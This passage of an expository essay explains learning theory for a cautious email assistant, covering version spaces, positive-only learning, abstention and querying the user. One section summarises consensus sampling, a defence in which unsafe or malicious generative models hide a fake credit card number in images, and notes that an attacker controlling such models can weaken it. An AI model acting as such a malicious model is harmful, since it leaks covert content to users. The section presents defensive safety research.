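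Utgoff and Mitchell wanted the learner to repair its own language, a process known as *shift of bias*. If the labels are correct and no description fits them all, the language must be inadequate, so the program looks for a new term. In their calculus example, a certain method can integrate the fifth and seventh powers of cosine but not the sixth, and the language has no term that covers 5 and 7 without also covering 6. The program can combine existing terms to get "5 or 7". It can also trace the solution backwards to find out why the method worked. The method needs an exponent c for which (c − 1)/2 is an integer, which leads to the new term "odd integer".

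"Odd integer" is much broader than "5 or 7", but the program chooses it because an analysis based on calculus shows that the method works for every odd integer. An email assistant has no comparable theory of why a user deletes things, so it would usually have to rely on combining terms. Utgoff and Mitchell also expected many of the proposed terms to be wrong, and wanted the program to add them tentatively and withdraw them if necessary.

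The larger problem for a cautious assistant is that the program changes its language only after a contradiction. The user's three labels fit the original language, so nothing prompts the assistant to invent "bulk mail" before it deletes the bank's email. It would learn of the problem only if the user noticed the loss and complained.

Inductive logic programming has a version of this idea called *predicate invention*, in which the learner adds new predicates when its vocabulary is too poor. *The Appropriateness of Predicate Invention as Bias Shift Operation in ILP* proves that, for some restricted languages, adding predicates doesn't help when learning has failed. Whether a learner can overcome the limits of its language therefore depends partly on the language it starts with. Dietterich also notes that inventing terms can't get around the limit on how many concepts are learnable.

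Modern neural networks learn their own features. Ebtekar and colleagues note that image networks with only a few built-in assumptions greatly outperformed systems that relied on hand-designed features, and that networks with even less built-in structure have since largely replaced those networks. A network that learns its features still needs some way to choose among the functions that fit its training data. Sterkenburg and colleagues suggest that networks may succeed partly because of how people collect and organise data, which could leave simple patterns for a network to find. If so, some of the choices designers once made when defining the vocabulary are now made when assembling the dataset.

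An assistant can learn the right vocabulary from earlier users only if it assumes that the next user resembles them. Ebtekar and colleagues show that the futility argument applies here too. Even if the assistant knew exactly what a thousand earlier users wanted to delete, all 2³² concepts would remain logically possible for the next one.

That is still progress, because this assumption is easier to test. A designer could ask randomly chosen users about all 32 kinds of email and check whether the language can express each person's concept. If the language succeeds for 598 users in a row, the designer can be 95% confident that it fails for fewer than 1 user in 200. The result applies to new users only if they come from the same population, and the test doesn't detect differences that the four attributes leave out.

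Ebtekar and colleagues propose preferring predictions that a short program can produce with access to everything the learner already knows. They prove that another predictor can do substantially better only if its code contains information about the data that the learner lacked. The ideal version is impossible to compute, and it depends on what the learner knows instead of on the choice of language. An assistant's knowledge, however, can include a great deal of text in which people discuss shops, banks and junk mail.

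Some recent robots get such knowledge from a language model. In *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026), a language model narrows a list of features to those that seem relevant to the task before the robot works out which of them the user's demonstrations left unclear. *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026) describes a system that asks GPT-5.2 ten times whether each feature is relevant. The more confident the model is that a feature is irrelevant, the more firmly the system treats it as irrelevant. Filtering features this way reduces the number of accidental similarities a learner has to consider, but someone still has to supply the original list.

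For a conservative learner, it is worse for such a filter to drop a relevant feature than to keep an irrelevant one. If the model keeps the number of letters in the subject line, the assistant asks some unnecessary questions, but if it drops the sender, the assistant can no longer tell the bank from a newsletter, and S again covers the bank's old, read emails. A cautious assistant should therefore require much stronger evidence to drop a feature than to keep one.

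## What positive examples alone can guarantee

Suppose the language can express what the user wants, but the user only shows the assistant emails to delete. More examples can widen a rule that is too narrow, but they can't expose one that is too general, because every email that fits the right rule also fits the more general one. If the user wants to delete only old newsletters but the assistant has learned "delete all newsletters", seeing a thousand more old newsletters would give it no reason to change the rule.

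The learner can guard against overgeneralizing by never adopting a description when a strictly narrower one also fits the examples. Linguists call this the *subset principle*. In a version space, this means guessing only members of S.

### Gold's theorem and tell-tales

In *Language identification in the limit* (1967), E. Mark Gold asked what a learner could identify from positive examples. He was partly interested in how children learn to speak, as Lange, Zeugmann and Zilles (2007) explain in *Learning Indexed Families of Recursive Languages from Positive Data*, but a "language" in his model is any set of strings. The learner receives a *text*, an endless sequence, in any order, that contains every member of the concept at least once and nothing else. After each example it names a concept. It *identifies the concept in the limit* if, from some point on, it always names the same, correct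 concept. It doesn't have to know when it has reached that point.

Gold proved that no learner can identify every concept in a class that contains all the finite sets and at least one infinite set. The same problem arises in a smaller class, which contains the set {1, …, n} for each n and the set of all positive whole numbers. Suppose a learner can identify each of the finite sets. The teacher repeats 1 until the learner names {1}, which must happen eventually because 1, 1, 1, … is a text for {1}. The teacher then repeats 2 until the learner names {1, 2}, then repeats 3, and so on. Every number eventually appears, so the sequence is a text for the set of all positive whole numbers, but the learner changes its answer infinitely often and never settles on that set.

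Negative examples remove the obstacle because they let the learner go through a list of all candidate concepts and name the first one that fits every label so far. Every wrong candidate listed before the right one eventually conflicts with a label.

In 1980, Dana Angluin showed which classes a learner can identify without negative examples. A *tell-tale* for a concept is a finite set of its members that no strictly narrower concept in the class also contains. Once the whole tell-tale has appeared, the learner can guess the concept without overgeneralizing. Angluin considered classes whose concepts a program can list, with a procedure for checking whether any given instance belongs to any given concept. She proved that a learner can identify such a class from positive examples alone exactly when a program can, given any concept in the class, list the members of a tell-tale for it.

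If the candidates in the number game are "odd numbers" and all finite ranges of odd numbers, then "odd numbers from 3 to 19" has the tell-tale {3, 19}. But "odd numbers" has no tell-tale, because any finite set of odd numbers also fits some range. A learner that can identify every range therefore can't also identify "odd numbers". If the ranges could span at most 100, two odd numbers more than 100 apart would be a tell-tale for "odd numbers", and the learner could identify the whole class.

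In this field, a "conservative" learner changes its guess only when an example contradicts it. Such a learner must not overgeneralize even temporarily, because no later positive example would contradict a guess that is too general. It can identify fewer classes than a learner without this restriction because of a limit on computation. A program may be able to list the members of a tell-tale without being able to tell that the list is complete, and then the learner can't determine when a guess is safe.

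### Classes closed under intersection

Gold's learner must eventually identify the target language exactly. An assistant that only needs to avoid wrong deletions has an easier task, and for some languages it can succeed from the first example.

A class of concepts is *closed under intersection* if the instances shared by any group of its concepts also form a concept in the class. The email language has this property. For example, "newsletters" and "old emails" share the old newsletters, which the language can also describe, while "newsletters" and "shops" share no emails, a case covered by the empty description. Ranges of numbers have the property too. The descriptions of unordered pairs of objects don't, which is why S could have two members there.

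If a concept class is closed under intersection, the intersection of all concepts that cover every positive example is also in the class, and it is the smallest consistent concept. If the class contains the target, the target is one of the intersected concepts, so the smallest consistent concept lies inside the target and produces no false positives.

Like Mitchell's guarantee, this holds for any choice of examples but fails if the target isn't in the class. Suppose the assistant describes emails by a range of ages and a range of sizes, and the user deletes anything that is either over a year old or over 20 megabytes. The first two deletions are a 400-day-old email of 1 megabyte and a 10-day-old email of 25 megabytes. The smallest ranges that cover both emails are 10 to 400 days and 1 to 25 megabytes. These ranges also cover a 20-day-old email of 2 megabytes, which the user wants to keep.

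### How much of the concept a box covers

A *box* is a description that gives a range for each of several numerical attributes. The smallest box around the positive examples has no false positives if the target is a box, but it may miss most of the target.

Suppose a concept has one attribute and its positive examples are drawn uniformly at random from the true range. Five examples divide the range into six gaps, and by symmetry each gap averages a sixth of the range. The learner's range runs from the lowest example to the highest, so it contains four of the six gaps and covers 2/3 of the true range on average. With n examples, the average is (n − 1)/(n + 1).

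With ten independent attributes, the learner's box covers on average (2/3)¹⁰ of the concept, or about 1.7%. An assistant with this coverage would almost never delete the wrong email, but it would recognise fewer than 1 in 50 of the emails the user wants to delete.

The usual sample bound for boxes makes no assumption about how the examples are spread, provided they are random and independent. With d attributes, a box has 2d sides. Just inside each side of the true box, mark off a strip that contains a share ε/2d of the positive instances. If at least one example falls in every strip, the learner's box reaches into all of them and misses at most a share ε of the concept. The probability that m examples all miss a given strip is at most e^(−εm/2d), so the probability of missing any strip is at most 2d times that. To keep it below δ, it is enough to have

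m ≥ (2d/ε) × ln(2d/δ)

The table compares this bound with the averages for evenly spread examples.

| Attributes | Average coverage with 5 examples | Examples for 90% coverage on average | Bound for 90% coverage with 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 67% | 19 | 74 |
| 2 | 44% | 38 | 176 |
| 5 | 13% | 95 | 530 |
| 10 | 1.7% | 190 | 1,199 |

The bound is several times larger because it must hold for every distribution with high confidence. In both columns, the number of examples grows at most slightly faster than the number of attributes. The difficulty for the email assistant is that a user will give it five examples, not 190.

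### Half-planes

Boxes are a favourable case. No learner can learn *half-planes* from positive examples alone, however many it gets. A half-plane is everything on one side of a straight line, the two-attribute version of the halfspaces that version spaces can handle efficiently. For example, a half-plane rule for email might add an email's age in days to ten times its size in megabytes and delete anything that scores over 400.

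To see why, place 1,000 points on a circle. For each point, some straight line separates it from the other 999. Suppose the learner sees ten random positive examples, and compare two situations:

- All 1,000 points belong to the concept, and all are equally common.
- One point is outside the concept but accounts for half of all the instances that the learner will have to classify. The other 999 points belong to the concept and are equally common.

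The ten examples look almost the same whether or not a point is excluded. To do well when every point belongs, the learner has to accept most of the 990 points it hasn't seen. But then it will probably also accept the excluded point when there is one, and be wrong about half of all instances. A larger sample doesn't help, because the same argument applies to a circle with more points.

The cautious answer is the set of instances that all the consistent half-planes share, which here is the ten-sided polygon whose corners are the examples. It has no false positives, but it contains none of the other 990 points. Intersecting boxes always gives another box, but intersecting half-planes can give a polygon with any number of sides, which is too flexible a shape for a learner to identify from a limited number of examples.

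The *VC dimension* of a class, named after Vapnik and Chervonenkis, makes this precise. It is the size of the largest set of instances that the concepts in the class can divide into covered and uncovered ones in every possible way. For half-planes it is three. Blumer, Ehrenfeucht and colleagues showed that a learner with both positive and negative examples can learn a class from random samples exactly when its VC dimension is finite. Learning from positive examples alone requires the VC dimension to stay finite after every intersection of finitely many concepts is added to the class. Polygons fail this test, because a polygon can include any chosen points from a finite set on a circle and exclude the rest.

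The early results were mostly negative. Balas Natarajan proved in 1987 that closure under intersection is necessary as well as helpful if a learner must name a concept in the class and may never make a false positive. Shvaytser (1990), in *A Necessary Condition for Learning from Positive Examples*, gave a condition that a class must meet to be learnable from a polynomial number of positive examples. Classes that fail it include several kinds of logical formula, the majority function, graphs with large connected components, and a neural network with a single threshold unit. Leslie Valiant's 1984 paper, which started this theory, also allowed only positive examples and no false positives. But its learner could ask whether any instance it chose belonged to the concept, as Hanneke, Mehrotra and colleagues (2026) point out in *What is Learnable in Valiant’s Theory of the Learnable?*.

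### Using the rest of the inbox

An email assistant can usually use the rest of the inbox as well as the deleted emails. The remaining emails are unlabelled, but they show which kinds of email are common.

*Learning from positive and unlabeled examples* (Mansouri and Ben-David, 2025) analyses a method that Bing Liu and colleagues proposed in 2002. Of all the concepts that cover every positive example, the learner picks the one that covers the fewest unlabelled instances. In the circle example, the excluded point would make up about half of the unlabelled sample, so the learner would choose a half-plane that leaves it out. The method can learn any class with a finite VC dimension d from roughly d/ε positive examples and as many unlabelled ones, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. The closed-world assumption would treat every unlabelled email as a negative example, but this learner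 will cover some of them if the positive examples require it.

The guarantee assumes that the unlabelled instances come from the same source as the ones the learner will have to classify. A new user's inbox may be empty, and the assistant might have to use a public collection of emails instead. Lee, Mehrotra and Zampetakis (2025), in *Smoothed Analysis of Learning from Positive Samples*, ask what a learner can do with an imperfect *reference sample* like this. They assume that nothing common in reality is too rare in the reference source. For every set A of instances,

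real share of A ≤ (1/σ) × (reference share of A)^(1/q)

where σ and q are known constants. If half of the reference emails come from the real source and half are irrelevant, the assumption holds with σ = 1/2 and q = 1.

Their starting point is a program they call *Pessimistic-ERM*, after empirical risk minimization, the standard method of choosing the concept with the fewest errors on a sample. Given positive examples P and reference instances U, it chooses the concept H that

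minimises |H ∩ U| / |U|, subject to |H ∩ P| / |P| ≥ 1 − ρ

When the tolerance ρ is zero, H must cover every positive example and as small a share of the reference sample as possible. This requirement is very close to Arbital's definition of a conservative concept. It also gives "as few things as possible" a meaning when every candidate covers infinitely many instances.

Running the program once isn't enough if the reference sample contains things that never occur in reality. Lee and colleagues have an example in which every concept is a half-line, either "at most a" or "at least a" for some number a. The positive examples are spread evenly from −1 to 1 and the reference sample from −2 to 2. This could mean two things:

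- Real instances run from −2 to 1, and the concept is "at least −1".
- Real instances run from −1 to 2, and the concept is "at most 1".

Each of these half-lines covers three quarters of the reference sample, so the program has no basis for choosing between them. If it picks the wrong one, it misclassifies a third of all real instances.

Running the program repeatedly solves this. If the first run returns "at most 1", the learner discards the reference instances above 1 and runs the program again. The second run returns "at least −1", which covers the fewest of the remaining instances. The learner accepts only the numbers that both half-lines cover, from −1 to 1, which is correct in both situations.

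In general, the learner runs the program 1/(σε)^q times and intersects all the results. Intersecting can only remove instances, so it could remove too much of the concept. But each result covers all the positive examples, and with enough examples, each result misses so little of the concept that the total loss stays below ε.

The argument about false positives starts from the fact that no run can discard more reference instances than the run before it, because otherwise the earlier run would have chosen the later concept. Each reference instance can be discarded only once, so with T runs the last one discards at most 1/T of the sample. The last run could also have chosen the target, which would have discarded no more than that. So at most 1/T of the reference sample lies inside the final answer but outside the target. Under the assumption about the two sources, this limits real false positives.

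The number of positive examples and reference instances needed is, up to constants and logarithmic factors,

(d + log(1/δ)) / (εσ)^(2q)

where δ is the permitted probability of failure. For q = 1, halving the permitted error quadruples the sample, and for q = 2 it multiplies it by 16. Computation is a further obstacle. Lee and colleagues give a faster algorithm for classes that low-degree polynomials approximate well, but its running time typically still grows exponentially in 1/ε.

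This guarantee is weaker than the one for boxes. It allows some false positives, and it limits errors as a share of all mail, not as a share of deletions. Suppose the user wants to delete 2% of their mail and the assistant misclassifies only 0.5% of all mail. If all those errors are false positives, the assistant deletes 2.5% of the mail, and one deletion in five is a mistake.

### When the answer has to be in the class

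The intersection of two half-lines is a range, which isn't in the class the learner started with. This is sometimes unacceptable, for example when an email program accepts only filters of a certain form. A learner that always returns a concept in the class is called *proper*. Requiring a learner to be proper changes which classes it can learn from random samples when all the examples are positive, but not when it sees both kinds of label. *Surprises in Proper Positive-Only Learning* (Ben-David, Mansouri and colleagues, 2026) determines exactly which classes remain learnable from positive examples under this restriction.

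The *closure* of the examples is the set of instances that all consistent concepts share. The closure is always safe to accept, but it may not be in the class. The best substitute is a consistent concept that rarely covers anything outside the closure. A class has *uniform exterior separability* if, for every η > 0, there is a number M, which doesn't depend on the examples, that meets this condition. For any finite set of positive examples that fits some concept in the class, there is a list of M consistent concepts such that each instance outside the closure belongs to at most a fraction η of them. Ben-David and colleagues prove that a proper learner can learn a class from positive examples alone exactly when the class has this property and a finite VC dimension.

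Half-lines don't have the property. Any half-line that covers both −1 and 1 also covers −5 or 5. In any list of such half-lines, at least one of those two numbers lies in half or more of them, so the condition fails for every η below 1/2.

One class with the property consists of {1}, {2} and every set {1, 2, i} where i is at least 3. If the examples are only 1 and 2, their closure is {1, 2}, which isn't in the class. The learner can instead return {1, 2, i}, with i chosen at random from N possibilities. It will probably choose the wrong i, but it has at most a 1 in N chance of choosing any particular number. Its false positive rate, averaged over its choices, is therefore at most 1/N for any distribution of instances. This example refutes Natarajan's conjecture that allowing false positives would not make any more classes learnable by a proper learner.

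This is an odd kind of success for an assistant that deletes email, because the learner accepts an instance for which it has no evidence, and its error rate is low only because that instance is likely to be rare. Returning {1, 2} is better if the email program allows it. Ben-David and colleagues also consider *stable* learners, whose answer doesn't change when they receive more examples that the answer already covers. A stable proper learner exists only if the closure is always in the class and the VC dimension is finite, which rules out random additions of this kind.

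### Generating instances without identifying the concept

Some tasks don't require the learner to classify everything. If the user only needs some free space, the assistant has to find a few more emails that are safe to delete, not all of them. Jon Kleinberg and Sendhil Mullainathan studied this easier task in *Language Generation in the Limit* (2024), with language models in mind. As in Gold's model, the learner sees a text for an unknown concept. After each example, it has to produce a new member of the concept rather than name the concept, and it succeeds if all its outputs are valid from some point on.

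They proved that a single algorithm can do this for any list of infinite concepts, including lists for which Gold's task is impossible. Suppose the concept is either all the positive whole numbers or all of them except one. "All the numbers" has no tell-tale, because any finite set of examples leaves some number unseen, and that number could be the exception. So no learner can identify every concept in this class. But a learner can assume that the smallest number it hasn't seen is the exception and name any other new number. If the exception is 2, this assumption is correct as soon as 1 appears. If there is no exception, the assumption is always wrong and keeps changing, but everything the learner produces is valid.

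After each example, the general algorithm adds the next concept on its list to those it considers. It then picks the last of these that fits the examples and lies inside every earlier concept that also fits them, and produces a new member of it. The examples eventually rule out every concept listed before the target that doesn't contain the whole target. The target then qualifies, because every earlier concept that still fits contains it. Any later concept that qualifies must lie inside the target, so once the search has also reached the target, every output is valid. The algorithm favors narrow concepts, in the spirit of the subset principle.

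The learner can't tell when its outputs have become reliable, which matters if a bad output deletes something. In *Generation through the lens of learning theory* (2024), Jiaxun Li, Vinod Raman and Ambuj Tewari used the *closure dimension* to determine when a fixed number of examples is enough to guarantee reliable outputs. The closure dimension is the largest number of distinct positive examples for which the closure can still be finite. If it is c, the closure is always infinite after c + 1 distinct examples, so the learner can keep producing new members of it. These are certain to be valid because every consistent concept covers them. If the closure dimension is infinite, no fixed number of examples is enough for every concept in the class.

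Suppose each concept consists of the positive multiples of some number k. After seeing only 12, the learner knows that k divides 12, so every multiple of 12 must belong to the concept. The closure dimension is 0, and one example is enough to guarantee further members, even though k could still be 1, 2, 3, 4, 6 or 12. In the class whose concepts leave out at most one element, the closure contains only the examples, so the closure dimension is infinite.

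Later work examined how much of the concept a generator can cover. In *On the Limits of Language Generation* (2025), Alkis Kalavasis, Anay Mehrotra and Grigoris Velegkas showed that a broad family of generators can produce every valid instance and no invalid ones only for classes that a learner can identify. Partial coverage is easier, and in *Density Measures for Language Generation* (2025), Kleinberg and Fan Wei gave an algorithm that always covers at least an eighth of the concept, measured along a fixed ordering of its members. They later raised this to a half and proved that no algorithm can guarantee more.

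Enlarging the class can also make generation impossible. *On Union-Closedness of Language Generation* (Hanneke, Karbasi, Mehrotra and Velegkas, 2025) presents two classes that each allow generation in the limit but whose union doesn't. At least one of the two must be uncountable, since otherwise their union would be countable and Kleinberg and Mullainathan's algorithm would work for it.

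## What to do when the remaining hypotheses disagree

A generator can produce only instances that every consistent concept covers, but an email assistant has to handle every email that arrives. After the user's first three labels, the four remaining descriptions disagree about the 12 kinds of email, out of 32, that have no attachment but are unread or new. For these, the assistant can abstain, ask the user, or estimate how likely each description is and act on the estimate.

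### Abstaining

Rivest and Sloan (1988), in *Learning Complicated Concepts Reliably and Usefully*, call a learner *reliable* if it answers "yes" only for members of the concept and "no" only for non-members. It may also answer "I don't know". A learner that always answers "I don't know" is reliable but useless, so they also require that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the learner answers "I don't know" for at most a fraction ε of instances.

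Arbitrary logical formulas are probably too hard to learn efficiently from examples alone. Rivest and Sloan avoid this problem by having the teacher split a complicated concept into simple steps and teach one step per lesson. Their example is the tax rule for who counts as a dependent. The teacher might first teach "my child or my parent", then "under 19 or in college", and later combine them. For each step, the learner keeps a small version space, a list of every formula that fits. In later lessons, it uses an example only if the formulas within each earlier list agree on it, since Mitchell's guarantee then applies. An email user could similarly teach "bulk mail" before "emails to delete", which would also add the missing term to the assistant's vocabulary.

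Rivest and Sloan assume random examples, which is unrealistic for a learner whose actions affect what it sees next. Li, Littman and Walsh (2008), in *Knows What It Knows*, therefore let an adversary choose the concept and every instance. The learner must either answer accurately or say "I don't know", in which case it sees the correct label. A single inaccurate answer counts as failure, and the probability of failure must be at most δ. The learner may also say "I don't know" only a limited number of times.

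If the language is finite and the labels are correct, unanimous classification meets these conditions. The learner answers "I don't know" only when at least two hypotheses disagree, so the label it then sees eliminates at least one. With N hypotheses, this can happen at most N − 1 times, or three times for the email assistant's four descriptions. Li and colleagues illustrate this with a bar where one patron starts fights and another prevents them. With 20 patrons, there are more than a million possible groups, but only 20 × 19 = 380 ways to choose the instigator and the peacemaker. The owner can therefore learn to predict fights while saying "I don't know" at most 379 times.

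For other languages the limit can be very large. Suppose emails have 20 yes-or-no attributes, the user wants to delete only emails with "yes" for all 20, and every email that arrives has "yes" for exactly ten. When an email arrives with a new combination, a description that requires only its ten "yes" attributes still fits every earlier label, because each earlier email lacked at least one of them. The assistant can't rule that description out, so it answers "I don't know" for all 184,756 combinations.

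Li and colleagues point out that a learner that guesses "no" whenever it is uncertain makes at most 21 mistakes in this language. All of them are missed deletions, which for an email assistant are less harmful than wrong deletions. It therefore makes sense for the assistant to leave undecided emails alone and learn from the ones the user later deletes by hand.

### How often a learner can be certain

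A *selective classifier* is a classifier with a rule for when to answer. Its *coverage* is the share of instances it answers, and its *risk* is the error rate among those answers. El-Yaniv and Wiener (2010) prove in *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification* that no classifier that guarantees zero risk can have higher coverage than unanimous classification. If a classifier answers when two consistent hypotheses disagree, the hypothesis that contradicts its answer could be the target.

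They also give a lower bound on coverage. Suppose the language has N hypotheses, there are K possible instances, and the teacher labels m instances drawn at random. If the language can express the target and the labels are correct, then with probability at least 1 − δ,

coverage ≥ 1 − (min(N, K) × ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / m

The derivation starts with a set of hypotheses that all agree on at most a fraction 1 − ε of instances. For this set to be the version space, all m labelled instances must fall where its members agree, which has probability at most (1 − ε)^m. There are at most 2^min(N, K) different regions of agreement, so the probability that some such set is the version space is at most 2^min(N, K) × (1 − ε)^m. Setting this equal to δ and using 1 − ε ≤ e^(−ε) gives the bound.

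For the emails, N is 136 and K is 32. By this bound, 252 random labels are enough for 90% coverage with 95% confidence, and 2,518 are enough for 99% coverage. The assistant would make no mistakes on the emails it classified.

This bound grows linearly with the number of hypotheses, whereas the usual bound for a learner that always answers grows only with its logarithm. El-Yaniv and Wiener show that this linear growth can be unavoidable for a learner that answers only when certain. Suppose the user wants to delete exactly one of 1,000 kinds of email. Each "keep" label eliminates at most one candidate, so 500 "keep" labels leave at least 500 kinds undecided. A learner that kept everything would be wrong about only one kind.

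With infinitely many hypotheses, coverage can remain at zero however many examples the learner sees. In El-Yaniv and Wiener's example, the hypotheses are half-planes, and the positive and negative instances lie along two arcs that bulge towards each other. A straight line can cut off any unlabelled point from the labelled ones on its arc, so the learner can't be certain about any new point. It could still classify nearly all of them correctly by choosing any line that separates the labelled positives from the labelled negatives.

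Coverage approaches one when only a few examples determine the boundary. El-Yaniv and Wiener prove this for half-planes and their higher-dimensional versions when the instances come from a fixed number of bell-shaped (Gaussian) clusters. Most examples then lie well inside the others of the same label and add no information about where the boundary can be. For d attributes and a fixed confidence level, the undecided share is at most proportional to

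(ln m)^(d²) / m

With two attributes and a million labels, this expression is about 3.6%. With ten attributes, it doesn't fall below 1 until m exceeds about 10²⁸¹. A guarantee that coverage approaches one may therefore not help with a realistic number of labels, although actual coverage may be much better than the bound. *Refined Error Bounds for Several Learning Algorithms* (2015) gives bounds that are typically tighter by at least a logarithmic factor.

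These results assume correct labels and a language that can express the target. *Agnostic Selective Classification* (Wiener and El-Yaniv, 2011) drops both assumptions. Under certain conditions, its learner can match the best hypothesis in the language on the instances it classifies, and it rejects a smaller share of instances as the data grow. But if the best hypothesis is wrong about an email from the bank, the learner may be wrong too. The exact method generally takes too much computation, so the paper uses an approximation.

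### An experiment with unanimous answers

In *Unanimous Prediction for 100% Precision with Application to Learning Semantic Mappings*, Khani, Rinard and Liang (2016) tested unanimity on a system that translated questions about US geography into formal database queries. They assumed that each word contributes a fixed set of query terms, but they didn't give the system the mapping from words to terms.

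The system didn't always have to work out which hypothesis was right. Suppose it has seen translations of "cities in Ohio", "cities in Iowa" and "area of Iowa". It can translate "area of Ohio" by taking the terms for "cities in Ohio", subtracting those for "cities in Iowa" and adding those for "area of Iowa". The result is the same whatever the individual words contribute. Infinitely many mappings from words to terms are consistent with the examples, but the system can check whether they all agree by comparing the outputs of two suitably random ones.

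Khani and colleagues tested their system on GeoQuery, a standard dataset with 600 training and 280 test questions. The system found the right query terms for 70% of the test questions, and could assemble 84% of those into a unique full query. It therefore gave complete answers to 59% of the questions, all correct. The best existing system had 91.1% precision and recall, so it answered many more questions but made mistakes.

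The perfect score was an empirical result, not a guaranteed one, because real English breaks the assumption that each word has a fixed contribution. The test set was also small. With no errors in about 165 complete answers, the true error rate could still be as high as 1.8% at 95% confidence, more than three times the email assistant's limit of 1 in 200.

In a separate test on artificial data, Khani and colleagues let an adversary corrupt some of the training outputs. The system kept every mapping that would fit if at most a given number of terms were wrong. Precision stayed at 100%, but coverage fell as the system allowed for more errors.

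Listing or sampling every consistent hypothesis isn't practical for a large language model, so later systems often rely on the model's own confidence, which is much weaker evidence than unanimity among the hypotheses. *KnowRL* (Kale and Dhami, 2025) cites research in which even the best language models misjudged their own competence in more than one in five cases. *KnowRL* uses reinforcement learning to improve a model's sense of what it can and can't do.

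### Consensus between generative models

Several separately built models can partly replace a version space. Kalai, Kalai and Zamir (2025), in *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI*, combine k models, of which the user trusts that at least s are safe without knowing which ones. The algorithm needs to be able to calculate how likely each model is to produce a given output. It repeats these steps up to R times:

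1. Pick a model at random and generate an output.
2. Calculate the probability that each of the k models would produce this output.
3. Accept the output with a probability equal to the average of the s lowest values divided by the average of all k values.

If the algorithm hasn't accepted an output after R rounds, it abstains. Suppose there are three models, two of them safe. If each model would produce an output with probability 2%, the algorithm always accepts it. If one model would produce the output with probability 50% and the other two with probability 0.01% each, the algorithm accepts it only about once in 1,700 times.

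Kalai and colleagues prove that the chance of an unsafe output is at most R times the average chance for the s safest models. This holds for any definition of "unsafe", even if nobody can recognise an unsafe output by inspecting it, and even if the other models are malicious. When s is 1, the algorithm resembles unanimous classification. A single safe model is then enough to limit the risk, just as a version space only has to contain one correct hypothesis. The drawback is that any bad model can make the algorithm abstain every time.

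How often the method abstains depends on how much the safe models' outputs overlap. If two of three models are safe and their outputs overlap by 20%, the chance of abstaining after R rounds is at most 0.9^R, which is 35% for R = 10 and 4% for R = 30. However, adding rounds weakens the limit on risk.

Kalai and colleagues tested consensus sampling on 30 image prompts with three sources, one of which hid a fictitious credit card number in every image. Choosing a source at random would produce such an image a third of the time. Consensus sampling never produced one, and its abstention rate fell from 37% with one round to zero with four. But the conditions were favourable, because the two ordinary sources were the same model and so overlapped completely. With only 30 prompts, the result is compatible with a failure rate of up to 12%.

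Language models may overlap very little when they write long texts, and the algorithm would then almost always abstain. It is better suited to yes-or-no decisions such as whether to delete an email, where models overlap whenever they agree. It can't correct an error that the safe models share, and small risks accumulate over repeated use.

*Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* (2025) finds that an attacker who controls the unsafe models can greatly weaken the protection. Because Kalai and colleagues' theorem covers malicious models, such an attacker can raise the risk to the theorem's limit but no further. The proposed remedy is to record how often the algorithm accepts outputs and exclude models that appear unsafe for a particular task.

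### Asking the user

Each answer from the user eliminates every description that disagrees with it. The assistant doesn't know the answer in advance, so it should prepare for the one that leaves more descriptions. The number left in that case is smallest when the question splits the version space in half.

| Email without an attachment that the assistant asks about | Descriptions left after "delete" | Descriptions left after "keep" |
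|---|---|---|
| old and unread | 2 | 2 |
| new and read | 2 | 2 |
| new and unread | 1 | 3 |

Asking about an old, unread email and then a new, read one settles all 12 undecided kinds. Starting with a new, unread email could take three questions. In general, q yes-or-no answers can distinguish at most 2^q hypotheses, so identifying one of N takes at least log₂ N questions, rounded up, in the worst case.

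Hypotheses may not be equally likely. In *Estimating Average-Case Learning Curves Using Bayesian, Statistical Physics and VC Dimension Methods*, Haussler, Kearns and colleagues measure the expected information from a label. This is highest, at one bit, when the hypotheses that predict "yes" have the same total probability as those that predict "no". So the assistant should split the version space by probability instead of by the number of hypotheses.

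The number of questions needed also affects the choice of language. This table shows how many questions it takes in each of the four email languages to resolve all remaining disagreements after the first three labels.

| What the language can express | Descriptions left | Questions needed |
|---|---|---|
| one sender or any sender | 4 | 2 |
| the same, plus "bulk mail" | 12 | 4 |
| any group of senders | 24 | 5 |
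| any set of the 32 kinds | 2²⁹ | 29 |

A language that allows any group of senders requires only three more questions than the original, and it prevents the assistant from deleting the bank's old, read emails without asking. The extra questions are worthwhile if losing one email is as bad as asking 200 questions.

Sometimes no question splits the hypotheses evenly. If the user wants to delete exactly one of 1,000 kinds, each "keep" answer eliminates only one candidate, so the assistant may need 999 questions instead of ten. A positive example ends the search immediately. In the original email language, one positive example leaves 16 descriptions, and changing one attribute at a time halves them with each question, as in conservative focusing in Bruner's card game.

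A learner can also save labels by skipping examples whose labels it can already infer. When Khani and colleagues skipped every training question whose answer followed from earlier answers, their system needed half as many labels to reach the same coverage.

Asking as few questions as possible, though, leaves no extra answers that could reveal a mistake. Every possible pair of answers to the two questions fits one of the four descriptions, so the assistant would not notice a mistaken "delete" for the old, unread email and could delete eight kinds of email instead of four.

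Allowing for one wrong answer raises the number of questions from two to five. With q questions, each description could produce q + 1 sequences of answers, one without a mistake and q with a single mistake. Telling four descriptions apart therefore takes 4(q + 1) different sequences, but only 2^q exist, so q must be at least 5. Five questions are enough if the assistant asks each of the two original questions twice and asks one of them a third time if its first two answers differ.

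A cautious assistant can ask fewer questions because only a wrong "delete" loses an email. It can accept a single "keep" but require "delete" twice before it widens its rule. If each answer has an independent 5% chance of being wrong, the chance of two wrong "delete" answers to the same question is 0.25%. But someone who has misunderstood a question will probably misunderstand it again, so it would be better to ask the second question about an email from a different sender.

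Repetition is much less efficient when the user is genuinely inconsistent, deleting some emails of a kind and keeping others. Li and colleagues treat such answers like tosses of a biased coin. To estimate the probability of "delete" to within ε, with probability at least 1 − δ, it is enough to have

ln(2/δ) / (2ε²)

answers. Getting within ten percentage points with 95% confidence takes 185 answers by this bound. It would be more sensible to look for an attribute that distinguishes the emails the user keeps from those they delete.

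### Weighing the hypotheses

If nobody is available to answer, the assistant can estimate the probability that each hypothesis is right. It can then add up the probabilities of the hypotheses that cover an email and delete it only if the total is high enough. For the user who would rather answer 200 questions than lose an email, the total has to exceed 99.5%.

Weighing the hypotheses by probability generally works better than choosing one consistent hypothesis. Suppose 90% of the probability favours "delete" and 10% favours "keep". Following the majority gives a 10% chance of error, while picking a hypothesis at random according to the same probabilities gives a 2 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 18% chance. Haussler and colleagues show that after m random examples, the average error is at most d/m for the majority vote and 2d/m for the random choice, where d is the VC dimension. These bounds depend on the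 learner starting with the right prior probabilities, so they don't replace Mitchell's guarantee.

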